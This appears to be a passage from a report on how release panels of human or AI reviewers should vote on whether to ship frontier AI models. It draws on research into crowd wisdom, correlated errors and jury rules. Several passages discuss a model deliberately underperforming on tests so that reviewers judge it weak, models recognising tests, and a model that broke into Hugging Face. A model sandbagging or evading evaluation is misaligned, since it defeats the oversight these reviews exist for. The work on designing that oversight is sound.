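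*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends further protections, including disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and standard contract terms that stop labs from shopping for a friendly auditor. It also proposes four levels of assurance, based partly on how much an auditor must rely on the company's word. Current practice reaches the first level at best, and the top two aren't yet feasible. If the auditor, the Commerce Department and the judge all rely on the same company's tests, one flawed test could mislead all three.

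## Hard questions and shared mistakes

How much extra reviewers help depends on what makes the question hard and how often the reviewers go wrong together.

### Three ways a question can be hard

Some questions are hard because the evidence is thin. If reviewers make independent errors and each is right only 55% of the time, the majority of a panel of five is right 59% of the time. Condorcet's theorem implies that a large enough panel would almost certainly be right, but reaching even 80% would take about 70 reviewers. A company would probably learn more by running another test than by adding another reviewer.

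Other questions are hard because they are misleading, meaning that the evidence leads most competent reviewers to the wrong answer. Whether a model has dangerous capabilities could be such a question if the model deliberately underperforms in tests, since a careful reviewer who trusts the scores will conclude that the model is weak. A larger panel is then worse than a small one, because its majority is more likely to make the common mistake.

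A question can also be too large for one person. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case would have taken one person nearly four months of full-time work. A group can divide such a job and benefit from covering more of the evidence, even if no two members read the same page.

A single release can raise all of these problems. With GPT-6 Astra, the refusal rate required a close call on limited evidence, the perfect honeypot score may have been misleading, and someone had to read the whole file.

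### A mixture of easy and misleading questions

Reviewers usually can't tell in advance whether a question is misleading. Suppose 80% of the questions a panel faces are easy, and each reviewer gets these right 90% of the time. The other 20% are misleading, and each reviewer gets these right 40% of the time. On any given question, the reviewers' errors are independent, and the panel decides by majority vote.

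| Reviewers | Right on easy questions | Right on misleading questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 84.8% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 85.7% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 85.6% |
| 21 | Almost 100% | 17.4% | 83.5% |
| Very many | 100% | 0% | 80.0% |

Accuracy peaks at five reviewers. Adding two reviewers can change the majority only if the panel was split by a single vote. A panel of five splits three to two on 8% of the easy questions and 58% of the misleading ones. The sixth and seventh reviewers therefore correct few mistakes on the easy questions, and on the misleading ones they overturn more right verdicts than wrong ones. A huge panel gets every easy question right and every misleading one wrong, so its accuracy equals the share of easy questions. With these figures, that happens to match the accuracy of a single reviewer.

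With the same accuracies, a panel of three beats a single reviewer unless more than 60% of the questions are misleading. For a panel of five, the limit is about 53%.

A panel can be more accurate overall and still have a serious weakness. Going from one reviewer to five raises overall accuracy by nearly six points but lowers accuracy on misleading questions by eight. If the misleading cases are mostly dangerous models that look safe, the panel avoids wrongly blocking many safe models but approves more dangerous ones.

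Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos studied this pattern in *Smaller crowds outperform larger crowds and individuals in realistic task conditions* (2018). The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, reports that groups of about five to seven randomly chosen experts are likely to outperform larger ones on questions with two possible answers. A small group reflects the majority view among experts less reliably than a large one, so when most experts are wrong, most of the small group may still be right, by chance rather than through better understanding.

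*Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, an earlier abstract by Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos (2015), gives the conditions under which a moderate group size is best. Easy questions must be more common than difficult ones, and experts must be further above chance on the easy questions than they are below it on the difficult ones. The example above meets both conditions. Its experts are 40 points above chance on easy questions (90%) and only 10 points below it on difficult ones (40%).

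Real experts seem to meet the second condition in several fields. The table's first two columns of percentages show how accurate individuals are on easy and difficult questions, using figures collected in *Social learning strategies* (Galesic, 2017). The last three columns assume, as in the example, that 80% of questions are easy and that errors on each question are independent.

| Field | Easy questions | Difficult questions | One expert overall | Best panel size | That panel overall |
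|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 88% | 34% | 77% | 5 | 83% |
| General knowledge | 86% | 38% | 76% | 7 | 84% |
| Economics | 86% | 43% | 77% | 9 | 86% |
| Medicine | 81% | 41% | 73% | 11 | 85% |

In every field, the panel beats one expert by at least six points, while making the panel two members larger or smaller than the best size changes the result by at most about one point. A company should therefore worry more about relying on one reviewer than about choosing between five and nine.

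Nobody knows the corresponding figures for AI releases, and the share of misleading questions could rise as models get better at recognising tests. The result also concerns majority votes. When reviewers average numerical estimates instead, a larger group has a smaller error as long as its members are diverse, according to Galesic's slides.

### Following the most confident reviewer

A chair who distrusts vote counts might listen to whoever is most confident. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) tested this with University of Haifa students who answered questions alone and rated their confidence in each answer. Koriat then paired students of similar accuracy on paper, with no discussion between them, and used the more confident member's answer to each question.

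In the first experiment, 38 students saw two brief displays on each of 256 trials and had to pick the one that contained an odd item. The more confident answer in each pair of students was right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the pair's better member. Adding a third student and taking the most confident answer of the three raised accuracy to 71.9%.

Koriat then chose questions so that a fair number of them would fool most people. Some students judged which of two irregular lines was longer, and others judged which of two shapes had the larger area. Another group answered general-knowledge questions, and those results are in the Koriat supplement.

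| Questions | Better member of the pair | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines, most people right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines, most people wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Shapes, most people right | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Shapes, most people wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |
| General knowledge, most people right | 80.6% | 85.6% | 74.7% |
| General knowledge, most people wrong | 23.1% | 19.2% | 26.5% |

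When most people were right, following the more confident student helped. When most were wrong, it did worse than either member of the pair, and the less confident student was the better guide. (For general knowledge, the drop from 23.1% to 19.2% was small enough to be chance.)

Koriat's explanation is that people draw on a shared stock of clues and feel confident when the clues that come to mind agree. Their confidence therefore rises with the number of other people who would give the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct. For example, someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia has more clues, such as the city's size and fame, and so feels surer than someone who half remembers that it is Canberra.

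A reviewer of a model that underperforms on purpose could be in the same position. The test results would all suggest that the model is weak, so the reviewer who has read the most of them may feel surest of the wrong answer. Specialists judging a safety case differ greatly from students judging lines, and they may know the limits of their tests. But like the students, they share a set of clues, which in their case comes from their expertise.

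Following the most confident reviewer would be safe if reviewers could recognise a misleading question beforehand. The Psychologist reported that Ralph Hertwig, then at the University of Basel, saw whether people can do this as one of two important questions for future research. For people who can't, a poster by Litvinova, Herzog and Hertwig (2016) found that always averaging is safer than always following the highest confidence. That finding comes from repeated judgments by the same person, so applying it to panels is an extrapolation.

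### Finding a minority that is right

A majority vote can fail even when someone on the panel knows the answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) gives the example of asking people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most say yes, because Philadelphia is large and historic. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence didn't help, because both sides were about equally confident.

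People who said yes thought nearly everyone would agree with them, while people who said no expected to be outnumbered. Prelec and colleagues therefore ask each person to answer the question and to predict how others will answer. They then choose the answer that gets more votes than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

They suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, but only 60% would if it weren't. People know these tendencies but don't know whether Philadelphia is the capital, so on average they predict a yes vote between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, below the prediction, so "no" is surprisingly popular and correct.

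The method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions. The questions covered US state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant, and the prices of artworks. The reduction in errors was largest for state capitals, at 48%, and was 14% for general knowledge.

The art price results are the most relevant to AI. Professionals know that most artworks are cheap. For a $100,000 work, an average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority vote had only a 10% chance. Each voter had allowed for the rarity of expensive works, so the vote counted that shared knowledge many times. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when only about 25% of the voters chose one.

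Five reviewers on a release panel could make the same mistake. If they all start out believing that most models are safe, a majority vote counts that belief five times, and the evidence about the model under review may not outweigh it. If one reviewer flags the model but predicts that the others won't, that reviewer may have noticed something they missed.

But the method is risky for a panel of five. Suppose the members predict on average that 95% of the panel will support a release, and one of the five flags it. Actual support is 80%, less than predicted, so the flag wins. When a small panel expects to agree, the method works much like a veto rule, and a reviewer with an unfounded worry has the same power as one who has found a real flaw. However, Prelec and colleagues found in simulations that the method performs well, though not perfectly, with small samples.

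They also warn that a voter could cheat by predicting low support for their preferred option, and suggest rewarding accurate predictions to discourage this. They don't claim that the method can supply knowledge nobody has. If every test of a model gave a misleading result, there may be no well-informed minority to find.

### Questions that a group can divide

Suppose a safety case has five long parts, one with a serious flaw, and each reviewer has time to study only one part properly. A reviewer who studies the flawed part finds the flaw 80% of the time. If five reviewers each take a different part, the panel has an 80% chance of finding it. If they pick parts at random, the chance drops to 58%, because some parts get several readers and others none. If all five study the same part, such as the test results at the front, the chance is about 20%.

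With ten reviewers and two to a part, the chance would be 96% if their errors are independent. So a company with a large file and enough people can get both wide coverage and a second opinion. With only five people it has to choose, and the case for a second reader is strongest for the parts that could hide the worst dangers. Someone must also combine the findings, since a flaw may lie in how two parts fit together.

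Working in a group has costs as well as benefits. Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) measured both on puzzles of different sizes in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*. Participants had to assign students to rooms, meeting the students' preferences as far as possible while obeying rules such as "Students A and J may not share a room". An easy puzzle might have six students, four rooms and two rules, and a hard one 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules.

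All 1,200 participants first solved some puzzles alone so the researchers could measure their skill. The researchers then randomly assigned 828 of them to work alone or in groups of three, whose members could chat by text and move different students at the same time. Each person or group tried five puzzles, one at each of five levels of complexity, with a limit of ten minutes per puzzle. To compare groups and individuals fairly, the researchers drew sets of three people who had worked alone and picked one from each set, either at random or based on the best earlier results.

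At every level of complexity, groups found better solutions than a randomly picked individual but slightly worse ones than the individual with the highest earlier score. Their relative speed did change with complexity. On the most complex puzzles, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and scored more per minute than the most efficient individual. The University of Pennsylvania's *Can we predict whether a team of interacting individuals will outperform* explains that the groups' gain in speed outweighed their loss in solution quality.

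According to MIT Sloan, Almaatouq advises managers who want a workable solution as quickly as possible to give complex problems to groups and simple ones to people working independently. Speed matters less in a release decision. If only quality matters, the experiment's results favour the best individual, provided the company knows who that is. The researchers knew because they had scored everyone on similar puzzles beforehand. AI companies have little comparable evidence about their reviewers, so the groups' advantage over a randomly picked person is the more useful result for them.

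Other experiments found smaller benefits from working together. Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2023), in *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration*, studied pairs in a citizen science project. The pairs gradually improved but in most situations did no better than individuals. People who had trained alone and then began working in pairs lost more in speed and efficiency than they gained from having a partner, even an expertly trained one.

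*An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* compared 47 teams of one to 32 people that mapped a crisis. People in teams put in less effort than people working independently. This doesn't necessarily make the map worse, since team members can help each other, but a company that divides a safety case among six reviewers shouldn't assume they will do six times the work of one.

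### How many independent reviewers a panel is worth

Even on an ordinary question with good evidence, a panel gains little if its members all make mistakes on the same cases. Adding reviewers doesn't cancel a shared error, which is a mistake that several reviewers tend to make on the same case. Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation, r, which is 0 if the reviewers' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

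Suppose n reviewers estimate a risk. Their errors all have the same variance, σ², and every pair of reviewers has the same correlation r. The variance of their average error is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

If m reviewers had independent errors, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five reviewers with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 5/3, or about 1.7 independent ones.

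| Reviewers | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| No limit | No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

As the bottom row shows, a panel is worth at most 1/r independent reviewers, where r is the correlation between its members' errors. Two reviewers with unrelated errors are therefore worth at least as much as a panel of any size whose errors have a correlation of 0.5. When the evidence is thin and each reviewer is right 55% of the time, even a correlation of 0.1 puts the equivalent of 70 independent reviewers out of reach, because it limits any panel to the equivalent of 10.

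The effect on a vote depends on how the errors are shared. Suppose the five reviewers from the earlier examples, who are each right 80% of the time, all accept the result of the same test for half of all models and judge independently for the other half. If the test is also right 80% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and their majority is right 87% of the time instead of 94%, which is still better than one reviewer.

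Shared errors have a larger effect on the reliability of a unanimous vote. Five reviewers who all agree would be right 99.9% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 85% of the time with the shared test. A chief executive who treats unanimous advice as near-certain could be badly overconfident.

The formula can also overstate the benefit of voting. In the example with 80% easy questions and 20% misleading ones, the reviewers erred independently on each question, but their errors have a correlation of 0.25 over the whole set because they tend to get the same questions wrong. By the formula, a very large panel is equivalent to four independent reviewers. But its majority is right only 80% of the time, no better than one reviewer. The formula describes how much an average varies by chance and can't predict which answer a majority will choose on a misleading question.

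### Why release reviewers make the same mistakes

The most obvious cause of shared mistakes is that reviewers read the same test results. Reading them more carefully won't reveal that a test was faulty, or that the model recognised the test and underperformed.

Reviewers may also work from the same threat models. If these leave out a danger, the file may still look complete to the whole panel. Members who share an employer hear the same optimistic account of the safeguards and want the same launch to succeed. OpenAI may have made a shared error of this kind when it underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face.

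Adding one person with different evidence can help more than adding several colleagues. Suppose four colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and an outsider's errors are unrelated to theirs. A plain average of the five is equivalent to 2.3 independent reviewers, compared with 1.7 for five colleagues. Giving the outsider more weight can raise this to 2.6. A panel made up only of colleagues could not exceed 2, however many it had.

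This assumes that the outsider is as accurate as the colleagues and has different evidence. An outside assessor who only reads the company's report may repeat the company's mistakes. One who runs new tests, or starts from a different account of what could go wrong, is more likely to make different mistakes. The company could divide its own panel similarly, with some members examining raw test transcripts while others look for attacks the tests left out.

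### Shared mistakes among AI reviewers

AI reviewers are cheap and fast, so a company could ask a dozen of them to read a safety case. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so they may be less diverse than a panel of outside experts.

The researchers compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. One, Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On the other leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. When two models were both wrong there, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

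Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed more often when they were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for anyone assembling a panel, because the most accurate models also tend to share the most mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also had some models grade the answers of others. The graders accepted a wrong answer whenever they would have made the same mistake, so they overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company. If a company used one of its own models to review another, the reviewer could likewise overlook a flaw that both models share.

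More recent experiments used the formula above to measure how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the models classified pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the most common answer among 100 people as correct.

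The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. The first five models provided 90% of that. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with about 94% in Kohli's simulation of independent judges with the same error rates. The simulation allowed for some questions being harder than others. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

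The best single model matched the panel on this task, with 71.8%, and did better on two others, with 84.2% against 77.7% and 91.2% against 88.7%. But Kohli identified the best model after seeing the results, and it varied by task, with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B first on the main task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first on the second. A company choosing one AI reviewer in advance might not pick the best one. The same calculation gave human annotators between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so people shared mistakes too, but fewer. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the correct answer was defined as the most common human one.

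The problem persists in newer models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested models on choosing the better of two answers, using one general set of examples and one about safety. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges on either set.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one model, safety set | Accuracy of the majority, safety set | Independent judges it is worth, safety set | Accuracy of the majority, general set |
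|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 68.0% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 68% | 67.3% | 2.0 | 90.0% |
| Those six and five smaller open models | 67% | 71.3% | 3.1 | 91.5% |

On the safety set, a majority vote of the three leading models was slightly less accurate than a single one of them was on average. Adding five weaker models helped, because they made different mistakes. On the general set, the three leading models did best without the weaker ones. A less accurate reviewer can therefore improve a panel, but only if its mistakes differ enough from the others' to make up for its making more of them. The safety set had only 300 pairs of answers, so differences of three or four points may not replicate.

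Using several companies' models gave Hossain and colleagues little protection against shared mistakes. On the general set, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among the three Gemini models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of models to check product descriptions for online shops, found more benefit from variety, with a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families. Its 21 combinations of models and instructions were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel still outperformed every individual judge. So a panel worth few independent votes can still be useful, but 18 votes out of 21 is much weaker evidence than it looks.

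These experiments used short questions with known answers. A safety case requires a reviewer to follow a long argument and notice what is missing, and models might share more or fewer mistakes on that task. For now, a company would be unwise to count several AI reviewers as several independent opinions. It would probably get more varied opinions by having one model attack the safety case, another read the raw transcripts, and a person judge the final argument.

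A company that planted flaws in old safety cases to measure its reviewers' accuracy could also measure how often those reviewers, human or model, make the same mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 of 100 planted flaws. If their errors were independent, they would have about 4 misses in common. If they have 12 in common, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the company would know that a third reviewer of the same sort adds little.

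## Which rule to use when a bad release costs more than a delay

A company that has measured how often its reviewers are wrong must still decide how many flags should stop a release. The right number depends on how much worse a bad release is than a false block, and on how rare dangerous models are.

### How many flags should stop a release

The five reviewers from the earlier examples review 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous. Each reviewer flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. The last three columns give the total cost of all the mistakes, measured in false blocks, when a bad release costs 20, 100 or 1,000 times as much as a false block.

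| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked | Total cost at 20 times | At 100 times | At 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block on three flags | 5.8% | 5.8% | 17 | 63 | 584 |
| Block on two flags | 0.7% | 26% | 25 | 30 | 91 |
| Block on one flag | 0.03% | 67% | 61 | 61 | 64 |
| One reviewer decides alone | 20% | 20% | 58 | 218 | 2,018 |
| Release nothing | 0% | 100% | 90 | 90 | 90 |

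If a bad release does 20 times as much harm as a false block, the rule with the lowest overall loss is to block a model when at least three reviewers flag it. The best threshold falls to two flags at 100 times the harm and one flag at 1,000 times. A single reviewer does badly at all three ratios. At 100 times, a company with only one such reviewer would do better to release nothing. With five reviewers and a two-flag rule, it can release about three-quarters of its safe models with a third of the loss from releasing nothing.

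Bayes' rule explains where the thresholds lie. Before the review, the odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 9. A flag is four times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, so each flag multiplies the odds by 4 and each approval divides them by 4. After two flags and three approvals, the odds are:

1/9 × 4² / 4³ = 1/36

Of every 37 models with that result, one is dangerous. Blocking all 37 means 36 false blocks, and releasing them all means one bad release. The company should therefore block such a model if one bad release is worse than 36 false blocks.

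| Flags out of five | Chance that the model is dangerous | Block it if a bad release costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 9,216 false blocks |
| 1 | 0.17% | 576 false blocks |
| 2 | 2.7% | 36 false blocks |
| 3 | 31% | 2.25 false blocks |

A two-flag rule is best when the loss from a bad release is between 36 and 576 times the loss from a delay, so the company needs only a rough idea of the ratio. But people with different interests can easily have ratios that call for different rules. In the earlier invented example, the company's loss from a disaster was 20 times its gain from a release, and the public's loss was 200 times its gain. An official who felt all of the public's loss but only a tenth of its gain would put the ratio at 2,000. If every dangerous model led to that disaster, the chief executive would want three flags to stop a release, the public two, and the official one,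 even if all three agreed completely about how accurate the reviewers are.

In practice, a dangerous model may do no harm for years, which lowers the ratio of the expected harm from a bad release to the harm from a false block. If a dangerous model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster as bad as 2,000 false blocks, releasing it is as bad, on average, as 100 false blocks. The rarity of dangerous models matters just as much. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, the best threshold at this 100-to-1 ratio rises from two flags to three, because more of the flags are false alarms.

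Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, proved a general version of this result. In release terms, the company should block the model if:

Σ wᵢxᵢ + ln(d / (1 − d)) + ln(L) > 0

Here xᵢ is +1 if reviewer i flags the model and −1 if not, wᵢ is the weight of that reviewer's vote, d is the share of models that are dangerous, and L is the cost of a bad release divided by the cost of a false block. With equally accurate reviewers, a simple majority is the best rule if the last two terms cancel out. In the example, that happens at L = 9, where the greater cost of a bad release exactly offsets the rarity of dangerous models. Under the theorem, the decider should ignore the reviewers if the last two terms outweigh all the votes together. In the example, that means releasing nothing once L passes 9,216.

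The theorem assumes that each reviewer is equally accurate on dangerous and safe models. Many reviewers may not be. The reluctant reviewers in an earlier example flagged only 40% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. A flag from such a reviewer multiplies the odds of danger by 8, but an approval reduces them by only about a third. If only one of five such reviewers flags a model, it has a 12% chance of being dangerous, and the company should block it if a bad release is more than about 7 times as bad as a false block. So a veto rule, which looks extreme for the first panel, suits this one fairly well. It would miss 8% of dangerous models and block 23% of safe ones.

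Nitzan and Paroush also consider only two options at a time, though they note that people can break a larger choice into a series of pairs. A company often has the third option of releasing a model with limits. Suppose releasing a bad model without limits does as much harm as 100 false blocks, releasing it with limits does as much harm as 20, and putting needless limits on a safe model does a fifth as much harm as a false block. The least harmful policy on average is to release the model freely on zero or one flag, release it with limits on two, and withhold it on three or more.

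### When reviewers share their mistakes

Shared errors weaken strict rules more than lenient ones. In the earlier example, all five reviewers rely on the same test for half of all models, and that test is right 80% of the time.

| Rule | Dangerous models released, independent errors | Dangerous models released, shared test | Safe models blocked, shared test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on three flags | 5.8% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
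| Block on two flags | 0.7% | 10.3% | 23% |
| Block on one flag | 0.03% | 10.0% | 44% |

If the reviewers all rely on the same test, lowering the number of flags needed to block a release from three to one prevents hardly any bad releases. When the test misses a danger, no reviewer flags it, so the model is released under every rule.

When reviewers share errors, a model they approve unanimously still has a 1.9% chance of being dangerous, compared with 0.01% when their errors are independent. If a bad release is more than about 51 times as harmful as a false block, the company should not release a model on that evidence. In this example, a model with exactly one flag is safer than a model with none, because a split shows that the reviewers weren't all repeating the same test result. Companies should not turn this into a rule, since real reviewers share mistakes in more complicated ways. But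 a company that wants such a panel to protect it better needs a second test more than a stricter voting rule.

The best rule is also harder to calculate when reviewers' errors are related. *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* derives the optimal rule explicitly for one special class, total interdependence. A company would need to know the pattern of its reviewers' mistakes to use such a result.

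### Giving better reviewers more weight

An accurate reviewer's vote should count for more, and there is an exact formula for how much more. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Nitzan and Paroush studied groups whose members have the same goal but different abilities. As *Ranking of weighted majority rules* explains, they proved that the best rule is always a weighted majority, in which a reviewer who is right with probability p gets the weight:

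w = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Reviewer's accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 70% | 0.85 |
| 80% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

A reviewer who guesses gets no weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their flag counts in favour of release. The weights come from Bayes' rule. They are logarithms of odds, so adding them is the same as multiplying the odds.

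Leaving costs and rarity aside, a company that knows every reviewer's accuracy can work out whether one reviewer or a panel should decide. In the panel where one reviewer is right 90% of the time and the other four 70%, the best reviewer has a weight of 2.20 and the other four have a combined weight of 3.39. The best reviewer's view therefore prevails unless all four others disagree, which is the rule mentioned earlier that is right 92% of the time. The best reviewer would have to be right about 97% of the time before the company should ignore the other four. With only two colleagues at 70%, the 90% reviewer should decide alone.

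The accuracy of release reviewers isn't known. Suppose a reviewer has been right in 16 of 20 cases. The 95% confidence interval for that reviewer's true accuracy is 56% to 94%, so the right weight could be anywhere from 0.26 to 2.8. A company would need several years to collect even 20 cases from real releases, but tests with planted flaws could produce 100 cases much sooner. If a reviewer got 80 of those right, the interval would narrow to 71% to 87%, and the weight to between 0.9 and 1.9.

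Until a company has such records, equal weights are the sensible choice. Guessed weights would tend to follow seniority or confidence, and neither is a reliable sign of accuracy.

### Why a veto can change how people vote

So far, each reviewer has flagged a model whenever their own evidence suggested danger. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed that a strict rule can give people a reason not to. They wrote about juries that can convict only if every juror agrees. The default in a courtroom is acquittal and the default in a release decision is that the model stays unreleased, so their terms translate as follows:

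| Jury that must be unanimous to convict | Panel that must be unanimous to release |
|---|---|
| Guilty defendant | Safe model |
| Innocent defendant | Dangerous model |
| Vote to convict | Approval |
| Vote to acquit | Flag |
| Convicting the innocent | Bad release |
| Acquitting the guilty | False block |

People usually defend unanimous juries by saying that they protect the innocent, even if they free more of the guilty. By the same reasoning, letting any one reviewer veto a release should prevent bad releases but also block more good ones.

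When one reviewer on a panel of five finds signs of danger under a veto rule, flagging them changes the outcome only if the other four approve the model. If those four approvals are honest, the chance that the model is dangerous is only 0.17%. If a bad release is 20 times as harmful as blocking a safe model, blocking is worthwhile only when that chance is above 4.8%. The reviewer may reasonably think that someone else would have seen a serious problem, and approve the model too.

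If everyone reasons like this, approvals carry little information, so reviewers who know that their colleagues sometimes suppress flags have less reason to suppress their own. The panel reaches a balance when no member would gain by suppressing more or fewer flags. With five reviewers in this example, that happens when each suppresses about 38% of their flags.

| Reviewers | Dangerous models released, veto with honest votes | Dangerous models released, veto with strategic votes | Safe models blocked, veto with strategic votes | Either error, majority vote |
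|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 45% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 3.4% | 48% | 5.8% |
| 7 | 0.001% | 4.0% | 49% | 3.3% |
| Very many | 0% | 5.4% | 52% | 0% |

Adding reviewers with vetoes makes bad releases more common here. With seven reviewers, the veto rule produces more of both kinds of error than a majority vote. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* describes the general result that, under unanimity, the probability of convicting an innocent defendant never falls to zero, however large the jury. Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* reports Feddersen's view that unanimity creates "perverse incentives" and can lead to more of both errors than a majority vote.

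Reviewers lose the incentive to keep quiet if the rule matches the costs. If a bad release costs 1,000 times as much as a false block, a 0.17% chance of danger is enough to justify blocking the model, and a reviewer who has found signs of danger should flag it even if the other four approve. At 100 times, that reviewer should still flag the model under a two-flag rule but not under a veto rule. A rule stricter than the costs justify blocks too many safe models and encourages reviewers to keep quiet. This assumes that reviewers share the company's view of the costs. A reviewer who cares less than the company about a bad release may still suppress flags.

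*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory in a laboratory. Contrary to their prediction, groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. For a release panel, that would mean fewer bad releases under the veto rule.

A model called quantal response equilibrium, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, could explain both the individual votes and the group results. Under a veto rule, a single mistaken flag is enough to block a release. Suppose each of the five strategic reviewers accidentally flags one time in ten when they mean to approve. These accidents would cut the share of dangerous models released from 3.4% to 2.0%, but raise the share of safe models blocked from 48% to 69%.

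Later experiments suggest that people do vote strategically, though less than the theory predicts. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* found this with simultaneous voting, using larger juries and a higher threshold of reasonable doubt than earlier work. It also cites a theoretical result by Dekel and Piccione that the same problem can remain when jurors vote one after another.

Unlike release reviewers, participants in the standard experiments know exactly how accurate their private evidence is. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, withheld that information and found that voters could still vote strategically. Release reviewers could plausibly do the same, even if none of them calculated the probabilities.

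*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds two features of real trials to the model: jurors can talk before they vote, and a split jury can end in a mistrial. With either addition, honest voting is an equilibrium under general conditions, meaning no juror gains by departing from it, and unanimity then does better than any other rule. For a release panel, the equivalent of a mistrial is a fresh review, so a company could reduce the incentive to suppress flags by letting a flag trigger more testing instead of a final refusal.

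### Averaging probabilities

The company can't tell from a flag whether the reviewer is slightly worried or nearly certain. It could instead ask each reviewer for the probability that the model is dangerous, and block the release if the combined probability is above a limit. A limit of 2% is right if releasing a dangerous model is 49 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

Suppose the five estimates are 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 1% and 20%. The company could combine them in at least three ways:

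| Method | Combined estimate | Decision at a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.4% | Block |
| Median | 1% | Release |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.8% | Release |

To find the geometric mean of odds, the company converts each probability p to odds of p / (1 − p), multiplies the five odds, takes the fifth root, and converts the result back to a probability. This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

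If the panel uses the mean with a 2% limit, any one of the five reviewers can block the release by giving an estimate above 10%, so anyone willing to exaggerate has a veto. The geometric mean is vulnerable to very low estimates. If one of the reviewers who said 0.1% had said one in a billion instead, the geometric mean would drop from 0.8% to 0.05%, while the mean would barely move. The median resists both kinds of exaggeration, but it would still be 1% if the most worried reviewer said 90%.

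The right method depends on why the estimates differ. If only one of the five reviewers understands the model correctly and the company can't tell which, the mean is correct, because each estimate has a one-in-five chance of being the right one. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the mean using the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know whom to trust. The mean of those estimates is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all the reviewers understand the model in the same way and differ because of random errors in judging how strong the evidence is.

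Forecasting studies support averaging the odds and then pushing the result further towards 0% or 100%, a step called extremizing. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) developed such a method in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* and tested it on the predictions of more than 1,300 experts about 69 geopolitical events. It beat several widely used alternatives.

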